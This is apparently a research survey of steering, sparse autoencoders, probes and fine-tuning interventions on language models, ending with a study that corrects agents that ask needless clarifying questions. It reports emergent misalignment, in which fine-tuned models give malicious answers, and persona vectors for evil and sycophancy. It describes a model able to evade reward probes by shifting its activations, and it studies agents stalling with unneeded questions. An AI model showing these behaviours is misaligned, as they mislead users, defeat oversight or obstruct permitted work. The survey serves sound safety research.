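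A small trial might show where a change will work when a description of the model doesn't. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with small trials using steering, which doesn't change the model's weights. For 3,000 questions from nine datasets, they found directions in a 1.7-billion-parameter model that separated right answers from wrong ones. They then tried to predict which directions would shift the answer when added strongly, and which would also disturb answers to other questions.

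Measures of how well a direction separated the answers raised the AUROC of these predictions by about 0.002, averaged over three models. Adding the direction weakly and observing the effect raised it by about 0.18. Jing and colleagues used these weak trials to choose a strength for each direction or to leave the model unchanged. For suppressing an answer, this reduced the rate of damage to related answers to 1.8%, from 6.0% with one fixed strength.

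The interventions were weak. The best kind of direction had a clean effect in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random directions. The measured effects were changes in the relative probability of two given answers. When the models wrote freely, steering didn't reliably turn wrong answers into right ones. Jing and colleagues also found that responses to steering were only weakly related to the success of ROME edits, so an engineer who wants to change a fact permanently would need to test the edit itself.

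## Steering and training with learned features

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) first extract thousands of directions from a model's activations and then try to work out what each one represents, whereas someone who edits a fact knows from the start what they want to change. Steering along a direction is a quick way to test an interpretation of it because it requires no retraining.

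### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

An SAE is a small network attached to one place in a language model, usually the residual stream after some layer. It takes in an activation vector $x$, computes a much longer list of feature activations $z$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from them. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write this as

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

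They used Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. There, $\sigma$ keeps a number that reaches a learned threshold and replaces anything lower with zero. To train an SAE, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text, collect its activations, and adjust the SAE's weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

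The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds $\lambda$ for each active feature, so activating a feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. The number of active features has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximation. The SAEs in Jørgensen and Hansen's main experiments had about 131,000 features, but only about ten were active on a typical token.

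Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The loss does not measure whether a feature is meaningful. The hope is that any piece of text involves only a few of the concepts a model represents, so the shortest description of an activation is a list of those concepts.

Giving each concept its own feature sometimes doesn't minimize an SAE's loss. Suppose a model has one direction for animals and another for dogs. Every dog is an animal, so an accurate description of "dog" needs two features and incurs a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. The SAE can reduce the penalty to $\lambda$ by adding the animal direction to the dog feature and leaving the animal feature off for dogs. The "animal" feature then responds to cats and horses but not to dogs. Researchers call this feature absorption, and it happens because it lowers the loss.

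In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The SAEs recovered 9% of those features. Real language models may differ from the artificial data, but the result shows that a low loss is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

### From a label to a prediction

Training gives each feature a number but no label, so someone has to work out what it represents. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes the usual methods, which are to read the text that activates the feature most strongly or to look at which tokens become more likely when it is active. There are far too many features to label by hand, so researchers often have a language model write the labels. The website Neuronpedia publishes these labels for many open models.

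To steer with feature $f$, Jørgensen and Hansen set its activation to a chosen value $\alpha$, decode, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, leaving

$$x' = x + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f$$

where $d_f$ is the feature's row of $W_{\text{dec}}$. A label such as "coffee" now implies a prediction, which is that raising $\alpha$ will make the model write about coffee.

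The best-known success comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024), which trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and according to Anthropic it did so in languages including English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek. When the researchers held the feature at several times its normal maximum, the model mentioned the bridge in reply to unrelated questions and even described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version.

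The label came before the steering, and the steered model talked about the predicted topic, so this was a fair test of that one label. But the researchers chose the feature from millions as a striking example, and a prompt could also have made the model talk about the bridge. The label also gave no reason to expect the model to claim to be the bridge.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest examples. Most of the time when the Golden Gate feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, because weak activations are much more common than strong ones. This matters a lot for using the feature as a detector, but less for steering, which pushes the feature into the range that the label describes.

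A feature's label may not predict the effect of steering with it, because labels mostly describe what turns a feature on, while steering depends on how the feature's direction affects later layers. So when steering fails, the label may be wrong, or it may be right but the direction doesn't control the behaviour. Even when steering succeeds, it may be pointless because a prompt works equally well.

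### AxBench

*AxBench* (2025), by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford, measures how often the prediction comes true. They took lists of concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features. For each concept, they gave the model ordinary instructions, such as a request for advice, while steering it towards the concept. A second language model then scored each response from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

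$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept gets nothing, and neither does a page of "coffee coffee coffee".

| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tunes a small edit to the activations) | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction per concept from examples) | 0.543 |
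| SAE feature | 0.165 |

The most informative comparison is between the last two rows. Both methods push activations along a single direction, so that limitation can't explain the SAE's low score. ReFT-r1 learned its direction from labelled examples, with steering as part of the objective. Orgad and colleagues note that interpretability findings inspired the family of methods that LoReFT belongs to, so the poor result here applies to the SAEs, not to every method with roots in interpretability.

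The test was somewhat unfair to the SAEs, because the other methods were built from the labels themselves. If Neuronpedia's label for a feature was wrong, ReFT-r1 still learned a direction for the concept as written, while the SAE had to use the mislabelled feature. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels could be part of the problem. They also tried choosing, for each concept, the feature that best detected it in labelled text. This raised the average detection AUROC from about 0.70 to about 0.92, but the steering score stayed at about 0.16. Wrong labels therefore explain much of the SAEs' poor detection but little of their poor steering. The better explanation for the poor steering is that the features' directions didn't control what the model wrote.

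### Choosing features that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov reached a similar diagnosis in 2025. They gave each feature separate scores for how well it describes the input and how clearly it affects the output, and found that few features score highly on both. Discarding those with weak output effects made SAE steering two to three times better.

Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and used the users' tags as labels. For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active, and looked for a tag that this share predicted well. They then discarded features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several forums, the average score was close to AxBench's figure for LoRA fine-tuning, though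 prompting still did better.

The LoRA comparison is weaker than it looks because LoRA's score is for the original AxBench concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags, probably because a tag like "baseball" is simpler than most machine-written labels, and LoRA might well have scored higher on them too.

Jørgensen and Hansen's check on where the improvement came from is more useful. They compared their selected features with random ones, using the old Neuronpedia labels for both, and the selected features still steered better. So part of the gain came from finding better features, not from correcting labels. This is consistent with the AxBench result, because Jørgensen and Hansen started with all the features and kept those that matched some tag well, whereas AxBench started with a concept and looked for a feature to match. Some features steer well, but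 an engineer who needs a particular concept may not find one that matches it well.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues found all three problems in one set of experiments. They steered four small models towards ten simple topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?"

- A feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to represent beans, including coffee beans, so raising it only sometimes produced the word "coffee". That is a wrong label.
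- Linear probes trained to detect the ten topics were 100% accurate on held-out examples, yet needed large pushes to change what the models wrote. There was nothing wrong with their labels. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes had picked up spurious correlations in the training sentences.
- Prompting gave a better trade-off between mentioning the topic and writing sensible text than any of the interpretability methods did.

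The best of those methods was the logit lens, which multiplies an activation by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely. Running it in reverse gives a direction that makes a chosen token more likely. Steering with these directions succeeded in about half of cases while keeping the text close to its usual quality. SAE directions were nearly at right angles to logit-lens directions for the same topic, even when both worked. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs and probes mostly find information about text the model has already read, while the logit lens finds information about the next token.

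Image models have the same problem. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, cite an estimate that only 10–15% of SAE features in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can be steered to a meaningful degree. They also gave eight machine learning practitioners a tool for turning CLIP's features up or down and asked them to debug two faults. In one, a word written across a picture changed its classification. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job to one of lower status.

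All eight participants corrected both faults, including some who had not identified the fault or the feature responsible. Anyone can suppress highly ranked features one after another until the answer changes, even without an explanation. Each fix also applied to only a single image, and participants worried that the fixes wouldn't work on others.

### Keeping regular expressions out of code

Sieve, a project from the start-up Tilde Research, started with a customer's problem. The customer, Benchify, was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to find bugs. Benchify didn't want regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text) in the tests, but the model kept writing them. Firmer wording in the prompt made the model neglect other instructions, and having a second model rewrite the answers hadn't solved the problem either.

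The Sieve researchers found SAE features that respond to regular expressions and pushed the activations back along those directions only when the features became active, so the other code the model writes should be unaffected. If the label was right, this would remove regular expressions and little else, and it did. Steering with these features also worked better than steering with directions from supervised probes, which the researchers had trained on examples they collected themselves. Lee and colleagues cite Sieve as a success but wrongly describe it as promoting regular expressions.

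In *Sam Marks's Shortform*, Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, called this the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice, if the result held up. Marks was surprised that a feature gave finer control than a prompt, and guessed that the advantage would disappear as models got better at following long instructions. Marks gave about a 30% chance that the researchers had just been unlucky with their probe data.

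A reader suggested the simpler method of searching the output for regular expressions and regenerating it if any appear. The Sieve researchers hadn't tried this. If a model breaks one rule 10% of the time, it needs 1.11 attempts on average to produce an acceptable answer. With twenty independent rules, each broken 10% of the time, it needs 8.2 attempts, and steering that cut each failure rate to 1% would reduce that to 1.2. So regenerating would probably have been enough for Benchify's single rule, but it takes many more attempts as rules accumulate. Benchify had not put the steering into production.

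Sieve is good evidence that the label was right and that the direction controlled the behaviour. It is less certain that anyone needed the direction, because the baseline is missing.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAE features as a way to detect harmful requests rather than to steer a model. Some of the requests were disguised with jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's refusals. The researchers trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others.

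The researchers predicted that a detector limited to a few SAE features would handle the new jailbreaks better than an ordinary linear probe. A probe can use every number in the activation vector, so it can more easily fit accidental patterns in the training data. If SAE features are the concepts the model uses, a few of them should capture harmful intent and little else.

Contrary to expectation, the linear probe generalized better than the detectors built from SAE features. It had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Detectors with about 20 features fit the training data but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

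Smith and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$. On new jailbreaks, its AUROC was about 0.04–0.05 lower, so the SAE had lost some relevant information, which relabelling can't recover. This result doesn't show whether a better SAE would find a "harmful intent" feature or whether the model has no such feature. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes.

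SAEs did help in one way. A feature that seemed to respond to question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, which revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing the data helped the linear probe too.

The team decided to put less work into SAEs, partly because other groups were getting similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with simple alternatives on many datasets. The SAEs at first seemed good at finding spurious correlations and low-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

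Marks replied that the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. Marks saw no strong reason to expect that improvement, so even a perfect SAE, with one clean feature for every concept, might give detectors that generalise no better than a linear probe. Marks would rather test SAEs on problems where nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, answered that the experiment was only one reason for the decision, and that if SAEs were such an advance, good uses for them shouldn't be so hard to find.

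Marks is right about the logic. Smith and colleagues' prediction depended on the SAE having found the right concepts and on sparse detectors generalising well, so its failure doesn't show which assumption was false. They also say they became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat the probe. The result still matters to anyone choosing a method today, because the probe took less compute and was nearly perfect.

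The start-up Goodfire argues that such evaluations underestimate SAEs by using clean labels and test data that resembles the training data. This criticism is fair for some of them, and Sieve's success with scarce data gives it some support. It applies less well to the DeepMind experiment, which used unfamiliar jailbreaks as test data. In *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, Goodfire had also promoted steering as more powerful than prompting, but according to a February 2026 notice on the same page, it has deprecated its SAE demo and programming interface.

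### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Prompting is hard to beat for changing what a finished model writes, but it is less clearly a rival for changing what a model learns. Fine-tuning often teaches a model more than its examples were meant to teach. In a much-studied case called emergent misalignment, a chat model fine-tuned on code with security holes gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

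Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, tried to prevent this without changing the training data. They looked for directions that became active during such fine-tuning, using SAE features and also principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. They read text that activated each direction, picked out those that seemed to represent something undesirable, and removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning:

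$$x \leftarrow x - VV^\top x$$

The columns of $V$ are the chosen directions, made perpendicular to each other and scaled to length one. During training, the model can't use those directions to lower its loss, so it has to learn the task some other way. After training, the researchers stop removing the directions, and the model runs normally.

If the interpretations were right, the model should still learn to write insecure code but give fewer malicious answers elsewhere. The rate of misaligned answers did fall, by about tenfold, with little loss on the coding task. A control that removed randomly chosen directions was less effective, so the benefit didn't come merely from constraining the model during training. The method also helped on two tasks whose training data contained a shortcut that stopped working at test time.

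This is stronger support for the labels than most steering results. People chose the directions by their apparent meaning, without training on examples of the misaligned answers, and the prediction was about behaviour on questions absent from the fine-tuning data. It doesn't show that each label was exact, because the researchers removed several directions together and a few of them may have caused most of the effect.

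A prompt may be competitive with concept ablation even here. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) added a line to the training examples that asked for the unwanted trait, and left it out at test time. This also greatly reduced emergent misalignment. Their explanation is that if the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. The method does alter the training data slightly, and it requires someone to guess the trait in advance, whereas concept ablation can start from whatever a researcher finds in the activations.

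### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, start with the name of a trait and then look for a direction, so there is no feature to mislabel. They studied three traits in particular: evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. For each one, a language model wrote pairs of opposite instructions, for example to be malicious and to be kind. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations under the two:

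$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

Adding $v$ made the trait appear in the responses, which is the basic check that $v$ controls the trait. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on datasets that induce the traits to varying degrees. The further fine-tuning moved a model's activations along $v$, the more strongly the model tended to display the trait afterwards, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.97. As a control, vectors for the wrong trait gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86. These also show that the traits are far from independent, since a dataset that makes a model more malicious often makes it more sycophantic too.

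They tried two ways to prevent the change. The first, subtracting $v$ from the finished model, reduced the trait but also lowered the model's scores on the MMLU exam. The second was to add $v$ during fine-tuning, which steered the model towards the trait they didn't want it to learn.

A simplified calculation shows why this might work. Suppose the training data fit best when the activations are $h + \beta v$. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing $\beta v$. If the researchers supply $\alpha v$ themselves, the weights need to supply only $(\beta - \alpha)v$. When the steering stops after training, the activations are

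$$h + (\beta - \alpha)v$$

The trait is gone at $\alpha = \beta$, and larger values should move the model towards the opposite trait. The model's other abilities should also suffer less, because no steering is applied once training is finished. Consistent with these predictions, steering during training limited all three traits in the experiments and preserved MMLU scores better than steering afterwards.

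So the direction did control the trait, and the explanation correctly predicted that pushing the model toward the trait during training would help prevent it. But adding a persona vector during training is very similar to adding an inoculation prompt, and the two are supposed to work for much the same reason. The vector has two advantages: its strength is adjustable, and it can screen data before any training, by measuring how far each example's response lies along $v$ compared with the model's own response to the same prompt. Neither advantage shows that the vector would prevent the trait better than a well-chosen inoculation prompt.

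### Features as rewards

Researchers can also use a model's internal features to decide what training should reward. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding factual accuracy takes a lot of work, since a person or another model has to check every claim. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, instead computes the reward using probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B. The premise is that these activations often contain information about whether a claim is doubtful, even when the model states it confidently.

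One probe finds claims that may be invented. The model then gets a chance to withdraw or correct them, and other probes score how well it does so. Prasad and colleagues predicted that training on these scores would make the model more truthful, not just better at getting high scores. But a model can raise its scores without becoming more truthful, by changing its activations so that a probe no longer detects a false claim. To prevent this, they ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The model in training could still learn to write text that the probes score wrongly, but it couldn't avoid detection by changing its activations alone.

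Hallucinations fell by 58% compared with the original model, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. That figure is for the trained model running with the probes, which still flag doubtful claims, so training alone does not account for the whole reduction. The natural baseline is a reward from a strong language model that looks up each claim. Prasad and colleagues used such a model to label the data for the probes, and the probes' main advantage is that they are far cheaper to run.

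The result supports the fairly modest explanation that Gemma's activations contain usable information about which of its claims are false. The probes would work as rewards even if Gemma never used this information itself, because a reward feature only has to detect the behaviour and keep detecting it as the model changes, whereas a steering vector has to control it.

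## Correcting agents that ask needless questions

Researchers usually test steering and fine-tuning on different problems, so it is hard to tell whether one explanation could support both. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) located one decision inside several small language models, then used this finding to steer and retrain the models. They wrote down their predictions and pass criteria before testing the changes.

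An agent (a model that carries out tasks) has to decide whether to ask the user a question. For example, a user tells the agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means, even though only one is addressed to Sam. The agent usually does the right thing a turn later, but the user has had to answer a needless question. Some requests are ambiguous, so a good correction has to remove the needless questions and leave the useful ones.

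### Twin scenarios and a rule-based overseer

Each scenario gives the agent a one-line request and a workspace of three items. The agent must reply with a single line, either an action on one item or a question. Scenarios come in pairs that share the same request, word for word, but have different items, which make the request clear in one scenario and ambiguous in the other. The software compares the two prompts and won't run if anything except the items differs.

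Zavattari and colleagues propose that a supervisor's correction of an agent marks a point where the model's computation went wrong. Their supervisor is a fixed rule with access to which item the request refers to. It flags needless questions and supplies the correct action. An independent annotator agreed closely with the rule (Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Still, such a rule produces much cleaner labels than a log of real people's corrections would.

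To find out what distinguishes a needless question from a direct action, the researchers needed models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted when the request was clear. Only five of the thirteen model families they tried qualified. Of the other eight, three always asked, two almost never did, and three couldn't keep to the reply format. Four of the five eligible families asked needlessly on 84–90% of clear requests, and Phi-4 did so on 36%. The results don't cover models that ask too few clarifying questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a benchmark on which ten models had this fault.

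### Reading and changing the decision

The researchers trained two linear probes at each layer, using activations at the last token of the prompt. The first, trained only on clear requests, predicts whether the model is about to ask a question. The second predicts whether the request is ambiguous. They refer to what the second probe detects as the model's belief.

The decision probe was nearly perfect in the middle-to-late layers of all five model families. As they point out, this proves little, because on Qwen a simple classifier that saw only the prompt's contents also predicted the decision, with an AUROC of 0.93–0.99. A direction that a probe can read may also have no effect on behaviour. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) read a variable almost perfectly from models at many stages of training, but pushing along the same direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model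 and stage.

Zavattari and colleagues therefore changed the activation and checked whether the decision changed. Let $h$ be the activation and $d$ the decision probe's direction, scaled to length one. They replaced $h$ with

$$h' = h + (t - d \cdot h)\,d$$

which sets the component along $d$ to $t$ and leaves the rest alone. At the milder dose, $t$ is the average among episodes in which the model acted. The stronger dose goes past that average by the distance between the two groups. If the component averages 4 when the model asks and 1 when it acts, the two doses set it to 1 and −2.

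They used training episodes to choose the layer and dose, then tested that choice once on held-out episodes in which the model had asked needlessly. The table shows how many of these decisions changed from asking to acting.

| Model | Depth of chosen layer | Stronger dose | Milder dose | Random direction, milder dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 97% | 20% | 0 of 74 |
| gemma-2-2b | 81% | 83% | 12% | 0 of 76 |
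| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 72% | 20% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 95% | 16% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 100% | 75% | 0 of 24 |

Random directions never flipped more than one episode at any layer. When Qwen wrote full replies at the stronger dose, 95% of them acted on the right item.

The comparison with random directions is weaker than it looks, because the researchers ran it only at the milder dose. They also set the component along each random direction to its average among acting episodes. That average is nearly the same for both groups of episodes, so the activation hardly moved. The control shows that the procedure itself doesn't cause flips, but not that an equally large push in a random direction would fail to cause them.

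A still stricter control is to fit a direction to scrambled labels. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tried this when testing whether models' explanations of their answers draw on the real cause. In one model, a direction fitted to the true labels had a clearly larger effect than a random direction of similar geometry, but a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect.

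### A correct belief that doesn't drive the decision

In every family except Phi-4, the belief probe placed episodes with needless questions on the "clear" side of its boundary, 65–84% as far from it as episodes with direct actions. This contradicts the obvious explanation that the model asks needless questions because it mistakes clear requests for ambiguous ones. The belief direction was also nearly at right angles to the decision direction.

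Zavattari and colleagues also tried changing the belief in Qwen and gemma. Making it strongly "clear" removed at most one of 74 needless questions on Qwen and none of 76 on gemma. Making it strongly "ambiguous" when the model had acted produced a question in none of 13 episodes on Qwen and one of 12 on gemma. Those last two samples are so small that the true rates could be as high as 23% and 35%. They didn't run this test on OLMo-3 or Nemo, so the evidence for those models is the probe readings and the angle between the directions.

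If they are right, training these four models to detect ambiguity better would target a part that already works. Better detection might help Phi-4, though, because its needless-question episodes were only 29% as far from the boundary as its direct actions.

A weak effect from editing the belief could also mean that the probe found only part of what the model uses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers this objection in a study of games, and argues that the model would still be failing to act on accurate information that is easy to read from its activations. That is a fair reply if the claim is only that there is a gap between belief and action, but it doesn't show that the model's whole representation of ambiguity has no effect on its behavior.

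Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a similar separation in the decision whether to call a tool (*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*). In the late layers, the direction for "a tool is necessary" was almost at right angles to the direction for "call a tool". They measured only the angle and didn't intervene on either direction.

### Steering when the two probes disagree

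The diagnosis suggests intervening only when the belief probe reads "clear" and the decision probe reads "about to ask". Zavattari and colleagues tested this gate on Qwen in three runs of 200 new scenarios. They measured the burden on a second simulated overseer, which watches only some episodes and watches more of them when it trusts the agent less:

$$B = \frac{W + 2I}{N}$$

$W$ is the number of episodes watched, $I$ the number of corrections and $N$ the total number of episodes.

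Gated steering cut the burden by 73%, 91% and 87% in the three runs. Total failures, including those the overseer didn't watch, fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Adding "do not ask unnecessary questions" to the prompt instead of steering raised the burden by 20%, 1% and 11%. In a blind comparison, the independent annotator found that 81% fewer episodes needed correcting with steering than without it, close to the rule's figure of 87%.

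Steering beat the simplest baseline, a single short instruction to a 3-billion-parameter model, but a better prompt or a more capable model might do much better. Steering also made the agent act a little more often on ambiguous requests, in 8–11 of about 100 cases instead of 5–8. The burden formula gives such an action the same weight as a needless question, though sending the wrong draft is clearly worse.

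On gemma, pushing along a "style" direction cut the burden by 89%, compared with 63% for the decision direction behind the same gate. The researchers computed the style direction as the difference between the model's activations when the prompt told it always to ask and when the prompt told it never to ask. Finding a direction that worked on gemma therefore didn't require the overseer's labels. Zavattari and colleagues conclude that the selectivity comes from the gate, and that the best direction to push along varies between models.

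They originally planned to study a different failure, in which agents repeated questions the user had already answered. This happened in 45–67% of episodes across three models. It disappeared in both models they retested when they included the agent's earlier question in the prompt, with no steering or retraining. Someone who had started by examining the activations might have blamed the model for a fault in the prompt.

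### Putting the correction into the weights

Gated steering requires running two probes whenever the agent is in use. To avoid this, Zavattari and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the overseer's corrections and on examples of good replies that the training should preserve. They used the same data and settings for two versions: a localized one that could change only a band of layers around the place where steering worked, and ordinary imitation training, which could change every layer.

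An edit passed if it met four criteria:

- it at least halved the overseer's corrections
- it reduced the burden by at least 50%
- it removed no more than 10 of about 100 useful questions
- it lowered the score on a short test of other abilities by no more than 5 points

| Model | Localized edit | Imitation training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | passed 3 of 3 runs | passed 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | failed its only run | passed its only run |
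| OLMo-3-7B | passed 0 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | passed 0 of 3 | passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | passed 1 of 3 | passed 3 of 3 |

On Qwen, the localized edit changed 8 of 36 layers and cut the burden by 84–86%. Imitation training cut it by about as much, but removed 11–14 useful questions and taught the model to repeat questions the user had already answered. The localized edit stopped gemma from asking anything, even when the request was ambiguous. It removed 51–92 useful questions on Nemo and 12–15 on OLMo-3.

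Phi-4's mixed result is partly due to the measure. In the first run, the overseer watched 61 episodes and corrected 10, for a burden of (61 + 20)/200, or 0.405. After the localized edit, it watched 48 and corrected 5, for a burden of 0.29. Corrections halved and total failures fell from 28 to 10, but the burden fell by only 28%, because most of it came from watching and the overseer regains trust slowly. In the next two runs, the burden fell by 49.5% and 72%.

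### Two rules that failed

After the first two families, Zavattari and colleagues thought they could predict which kind of edit would work from the cosine between the decision and style directions, which was about 0.12 on Qwen and 0.52 on gemma. Perhaps a narrow edit could change the decision cleanly when the two directions were nearly at right angles, but not when they overlapped. OLMo-3 had a cosine of 0.07, so they predicted that the localized edit would pass and that imitation training would lose too many useful questions. Instead, the localized edit failed and imitation training kept enough useful questions.

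The researchers then noticed that the steering effect peaked about halfway through OLMo-3 but much later in Qwen and Gemma. Their revised rule was that localized edits fail when the peak is near the middle. On Nemo, both rules correctly predicted failure. On Phi-4, the cosine rule predicted that the localized edit would pass, while the depth rule predicted that it would remove too many useful questions. In the first run, the edit kept enough useful questions but didn't reduce the burden enough, so both rules were wrong. The researchers had set a stopping rule to avoid endless revision. It didn't quite cover this case, but they followed its intent and proposed no third rule.

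The OLMo-3 result is convincing evidence against the cosine rule because it held in all three runs. Phi-4 is a poor test of either rule because its result changed between runs. In the second run, the edit failed, as the depth rule had predicted, because it removed 11 useful questions, one over the limit. In the third run, it passed every criterion, as the cosine rule had predicted.

### Why the explanation supported one change better than another

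For the four families other than Phi-4, the explanation is that the decision to ask depends on a particular direction at a particular depth, and that the model's information about ambiguity doesn't control that decision. Gated steering requires little more than this. The gate reads the ambiguity from one place and changes the decision in another, supplying the missing connection from outside the model.

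A weight edit has to create that connection inside the model, and the explanation doesn't specify how training will do so. Training may instead produce a cruder policy, such as never asking. Zavattari and colleagues saw this on gemma when they varied how many layers the edit could change. With 3 layers, the model couldn't learn the corrections. With 8–12, it learned never to ask. Only with 18 of its 26 layers did it learn to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones. An engineer who knows where a decision happens still doesn't know how much of the network must change to make that decision depend on something new. Research on editing facts found a similar mismatch between where information appears and where an edit works.

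The failed edits are therefore only weak evidence against the explanation, which didn't imply that they would succeed. But they are a reason not to assume that a successful steering experiment also shows which layers to train.

An explanation can also let you remove a behavior without letting you restore it. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied a small model that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and later in training went back to "he". They attributed the reversal to how rarely the training text supported the rule. As they predicted, replacing all the supporting pronouns in a text where the rule normally survives eliminated the rule in all three runs. But adding support to the text where the rule dies didn't bring it back, even at three times the density that sustained the rule elsewhere.

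### Predictions fixed in advance

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes testing an explanation by fixing a prediction in advance, intervening with controls, and then testing on unfamiliar data. When Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed to meet thresholds set in advance.

Zavattari and colleagues kept their predictions in private notes and don't call this pre-registration, because readers have only their word for the order of events. Others commit their predictions to a version-control system such as git, which leaves a dated record. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) cautions that a git timestamp records the order but doesn't enforce it. A 2020 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS adopted a stronger practice, in which reviewers assess the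 protocol before any results exist.

Attractive explanations have often failed strict tests of this kind. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied a model that sends each token to a few of 128 subnetworks, called experts. They named six groups of experts that seemed to specialise in a language or skill, then disabled each group. Only the Arabic group passed their strictest test, which required that disabling the group damage Arabic and do little damage elsewhere. Li and Sreedhar report that 22 of their registered predictions passed, 12 failed, and 8 had no valid score.

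A threshold set in advance can still be too easy to meet. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of a tiny transformer. When McCann applied them to that same network, the explanation was bound to meet three because of how the comparison worked, and it missed the fourth.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) is the closest comparison to the study of needless questions. It examines models that write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. Agarwal and colleagues found that late layers determine the sign in all five models they steered. They registered six predictions for each model, and 23 of the 29 they could score passed. They correctly predicted that Phi-4 would resist steering. Removing the "minus" direction flipped only 10 of 281 wrong minus signs, whereas Zavattari and colleagues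 had flipped all 24 of Phi-4's needless questions.

The two studies built their directions differently, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that how easily a model can be steered depends on the decision. Agarwal and colleagues say Phi-4 resists steering because about 15 layers all contribute to the sign and the margin in its favour is very large. They also tested a random direction of the same size, a control that Zavattari and colleagues lacked, and it flipped one of 923 cases. However, their steering had no gate, and it also removed correct minus signs. On determinant problems in Llama 3.3 70B, it broke 131 of the 138 correct cases they tested.

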